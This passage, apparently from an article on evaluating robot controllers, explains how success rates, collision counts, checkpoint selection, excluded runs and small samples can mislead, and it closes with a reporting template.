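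A weak controller probably succeeds mostly in easy scenarios, where a disturbance does the least harm. Suppose that 40 of 100 scenarios are easy and both controllers pass all of them, while the strong one also passes 50 harder ones. The disturbance makes each controller fail 4 easy scenarios and makes the strong one fail 14 of the harder ones. The weak controller drops from 40 passes to 36, a 10% fall, and the strong one from 90 to 72, a 20% fall. The strong controller's relative drop is twice as large, even though it still passes as many easy scenarios as the weak one, plus 36 harder ones that the weak one fails even without the disturbance.

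A controller can lose less success under perturbation simply because it had less to lose. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the success rate of the model UniVLA fell by 39 points under perturbation and that of OpenVLA-OFT by 44, but UniVLA started lower and ended with 39.7% of rollouts successful, against 48.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Robust training that lowers success under ordinary conditions likewise shrinks the drop, even if success under perturbation does not improve. Besides reporting both success rates, testers can restrict the comparison to scenarios that both controllers pass under ordinary conditions. They need to run each scenario several times, because a controller that passed once by luck will often fail the next time with or without a disturbance.

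### Collision counts and idle robots

A robot that never moves will rarely hit anything, and a robust controller that has become too cautious gets some of the same reduction in collisions.

In the pancake task that Kress-Gazit and colleagues used as an example, one controller had no collisions in 23 runs but served the pancake only 4 times, while another had two collisions in 17 runs and served it 11 times. A safety table with only the collision count would rank the first controller higher, although the second is better for most purposes. The count would not establish that the first controller is safer either, since no collisions in 23 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

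Automatic scores can reward inaction even more directly. The same team's rule for pushing a bowl required the arm to stay above a certain height while in contact, and it can return a margin instead of a yes or no. Runs in which the arm never touched the bowl scored about 80, because the margin then comes from the contact sensor. Runs in which it did touch the bowl scored around zero, because the margin then comes from the height in metres. Ranking the six controllers by average margin would therefore favour those that missed the bowl most often.

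Testers can avoid this problem with a table that counts the runs that finished cleanly, finished after a collision, failed without a collision, ended in a collision, or never started. The types of failure matter as well, because a warehouse might accept one fault and not another. At PhAIL, the operator had to stop SmolVLA for safety in 18.6% of episodes and ACT in only 2.0%, but ACT had a problem with losing items.

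### A scenario that always fails

Two controllers could each succeed in 90% of runs over ten scenarios. The first fails 10% of its runs in every scenario. The second always passes nine scenarios and always fails the tenth, which involves a doorway. If the robot can retry once after a failure, the first controller's success rate rises to 99%, provided its failures are independent. The second controller still succeeds in only 90% of runs, and is useless in a building where every job involves that doorway.

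Such failures are especially hard to see in averages over many disturbances. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 48.6% on *LIBERO-MOR*, but it succeeded in only about 2 of 600 rollouts when distracting text was added to the instruction. That test is one of 22 perturbations, so even perfect success on it would have raised the average by less than five points. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a comparison of openly available models, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest success rate on unaltered tasks and averaged 73.9% under perturbation, but only 40.2% when the camera changed. OpenPI averaged 85.3% under perturbation and scored at least 70.6% on every type of change.

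Publishing the result for each scenario solves this but can lead readers to read too much into a single low score. Suppose a controller has a true success rate of 80% everywhere, and testers run it five times in each of 20 scenarios. There is a 70% chance that the controller will succeed two times or fewer in at least one scenario. Testers should repeat the worst scenarios with fresh runs before they call them weaknesses.

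### Choosing the checkpoint on the test

Many teams test several checkpoints of each controller and publish the best result, which is partly luck. If a controller's true success rate is 60% at every checkpoint, and a team tests 20 checkpoints with ten rollouts each, the best one will score about 87% on average. With only five checkpoints, the best will average about 77%. A robust controller that trained for longer and saved more checkpoints could therefore score about ten points higher than another controller with the same true success rate.

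In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of checkpoint affects scores on simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot. They tested about 20 checkpoints per training run, with 100 rollouts each. Depending on the training method, the best checkpoint scored on average 5.5 to 13.6 points higher than the mean of the last five. On a plate-moving task, the choice reversed the order of two methods. ACT was ahead of Diffusion Policy by best checkpoint (70.0% to 67.3%) but behind it by the mean of the last five (60.1% to 61.7%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so neither is good evidence that one method is better.

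Luck caused only part of the difference. A method called DEAS closed the dishwasher in 97% of rollouts at its best point in training and in 27% at the end, so stopping earlier would have helped. But a developer has to use scenarios outside the final test to choose when to stop.

Selecting the best test scores favours methods with more erratic results, even when a paper applies the same rule to every method. *SOAR* (2026), which presents a way to generate robot actions in a single step, follows earlier papers in averaging each run's five highest test scores. It also tests the final checkpoints of SOAR and a close competitor on separate episodes, which other papers should do too. In that test, SOAR's success rate on three simulated hand tasks was 77.1%, compared with 79.8% under the original rule. SOAR stayed ahead of the competitor in all five groups of tasks, so the selection had not created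 its lead.

### The strength of the disturbance

A result such as "robust to blur" means little without the amount of blur. *LIBERO-MOR* used three strengths of blur, and the table shows how much of its ordinary success rate each model kept, as a share.

| Model | Mild blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |

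A test with only mild blur would have given almost equal results for π0.5 and TBD-VLA. With strong blur, one hardly ever succeeds, while the other does no worse than with mild blur.

Readers need to know the unit of an adversarial attack's perturbation budget. A budget of 0.03 allows a change of about 8 colour levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but may allow only about 2 levels if the software rescales images to a standard deviation of 1. Readers also need to know which algorithm computed the attack, how many steps and attempts it had, and whether it was computed on the tested controller or a different one, since a weak attack makes any controller look robust.

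### Runs that leave the count

Testers can change a controller's success rate by excluding runs. Suppose two controllers each succeed in 12 of 20 runs. The first fails in the other eight. The second fails in four and triggers the arm's force limit in four more, and the testers exclude those last four as hardware faults. The first controller then scores 60% and the second scores 75%, or 12 of 16. If the second controller triggered the limit by pressing too hard, the testers have excluded four of its failures.

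Some exclusions are justified. Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026), in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, tested controllers that had to put a box on a circular mark in 200 simulated scenarios. In five, the box started directly above the mark, so the simulator registered a success within 0.3 seconds, before the arm had done anything. A controller that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Kshirsagar and Rypkema left out these five scenarios, explained why, and reported the results with and without them. Three training seeds of one controller scored 2.6%, 5.1% and 11.8% without the five and 5.0%, 7.5% and 14.0% with them. The exclusion is fair because the same five scenarios succeeded immediately for every controller. The researchers also watched the recording of every remaining success instead of relying on the simulator's label.

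Human help increases the number of successes. If an arm completes 14 of 20 tasks, but in six of those 14 a person pushed a dropped object back within reach, its success rate without help is 40%, not 70%. Both figures may be useful, but the 70% rate applies only when a person is there to help.

The definition of success can change a score as much as any of this. According to Abuelsamen, 98 of the 113 method papers give a success criterion, and no two give the same one. DexTrack published each success rate under two sets of thresholds, and the two rates for the same rollouts could differ by almost 20 percentage points. The widely quoted 94% success rate for a simulated handover by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues includes cases in which the object passed through the giver's hand because the simulator had failed to resolve the collision.

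Who or what applies the criterion also matters. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 methods of judging a robot's behaviour, from human raters to neural networks. They concluded that the cheaper and faster a judgement is, the less one can infer about the task from a high score. This is a pattern in their classification, not a measured law. Still, if a developer trained and tested a controller with the same automatic judge, the controller may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

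### The cost of physical runs

The best defence of small tests is that physical runs take a lot of time and can damage the robot. Abuelsamen proposes 57 matched runs and 100 runs with unfamiliar objects for each controller and task. Comparing two controllers on three tasks would then take 942 runs, or about 16 hours at one minute per run and 78 hours at five minutes, not counting repairs or scoring. Nobody has carried out this protocol, and a research group with one fragile robot hand may reasonably decide that it can't do so many runs.

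Small tests can also be enough. If a standard controller succeeds in 0 of 10 runs with a shifted camera and a robust one succeeds in 9 of 10, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, and more runs would add little. A developer who wants to know where a controller fails may also learn more from 20 runs on each of five tasks than from 100 runs on one.

These reasons for running few trials don't justify leaving out how uncertain the results are. *NoTVLA* (2025), which presents a method of adapting vision-language models to robots, uses 20 real runs per task and omits confidence intervals to keep its tables compact. It describes the real-robot results as sanity checks, but that warning is lost when someone copies a percentage from the table. Lack of space is a weak excuse. *LLMs as MDP Designers* has one short table that gives the interval for every possible result out of ten, from 0–28%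 for no successes to 72–100% for ten, and readers can use it to interpret all the other tables. Yang and colleagues ran each RoboLab task ten times per controller, published only totals across tasks, and advised at least 100 runs for claims about a single task.

*When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026), which tests whether data from older robot set-ups helps to train a controller for a new one, is a good model in most respects. It counts partly finished tasks as failures, sets a time limit for each type of task, and applies Fisher's test to every comparison. It treats losses that are not significant as noise, which is reasonable if this only means that it doesn't claim any harm, but a non-significant result doesn't show that there was none. In STRONG-VLA's real-arm test, for instance, the robust model had two fewer successes than the original in 20 ordinary runs. The difference is not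 significant, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 13.

Small studies are also more useful to others when they report the number of runs and successes. If five laboratories each publish these counts for 20 runs on the same scenarios with the same success criterion, a reader can pool them into a sample of 100 runs, which is not possible if they report only percentages.

### A reporting template

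The table below lists what readers need to check a comparison for these faults. The examples describe an imaginary test of a standard and a robust network on the carrier robot, with and without a load, in 400 runs. Pei's proposed record for hands includes some items worth adding for a robot in regular use, such as operating hours, repairs and human takeovers per hour.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
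|---|---|---|
| Controllers | training method, data, amount of training, rule for choosing the checkpoint | standard and safety level 1; same scans; 200 passes through the data; last checkpoint |
| Seeds | number per method, with the result of each | 5 per method, including the worst |
| Scenarios | number, how the testers chose them, which ones developers knew | 20 new paths; 10 require driving and 10 require a stop |
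| Conditions | every disturbance and its strength; for attacks, the budget, unit and algorithm | no load; 10-kilogram load |
| Success criterion | exact wording, time limit, who or what judged | driving paths: reaches the end within 60 seconds without touching anything; blinded judge |
| Counts per scenario | successes and runs for each method and condition | hallway with load: standard 3 of 5, robust 1 of 5 |
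| Intervals | range for each rate and for the difference, and what it covers | 3 of 5: 23% to 88%, for new seeds in this hallway |
| Failure types | number of each, including runs that never started | robust with load, 40 failures: 22 early stops, 9 never started, 6 lost the operator, 3 collisions |
| Control software | version, command rate, speed limits, any difference between controllers | same version for both; 10 commands a second; at most 0.5 metres a second |
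| Exclusions | every omitted or repeated run and every human intervention, with the reason | 4 repeats after the scanner lost power, 2 per method; no help during runs |
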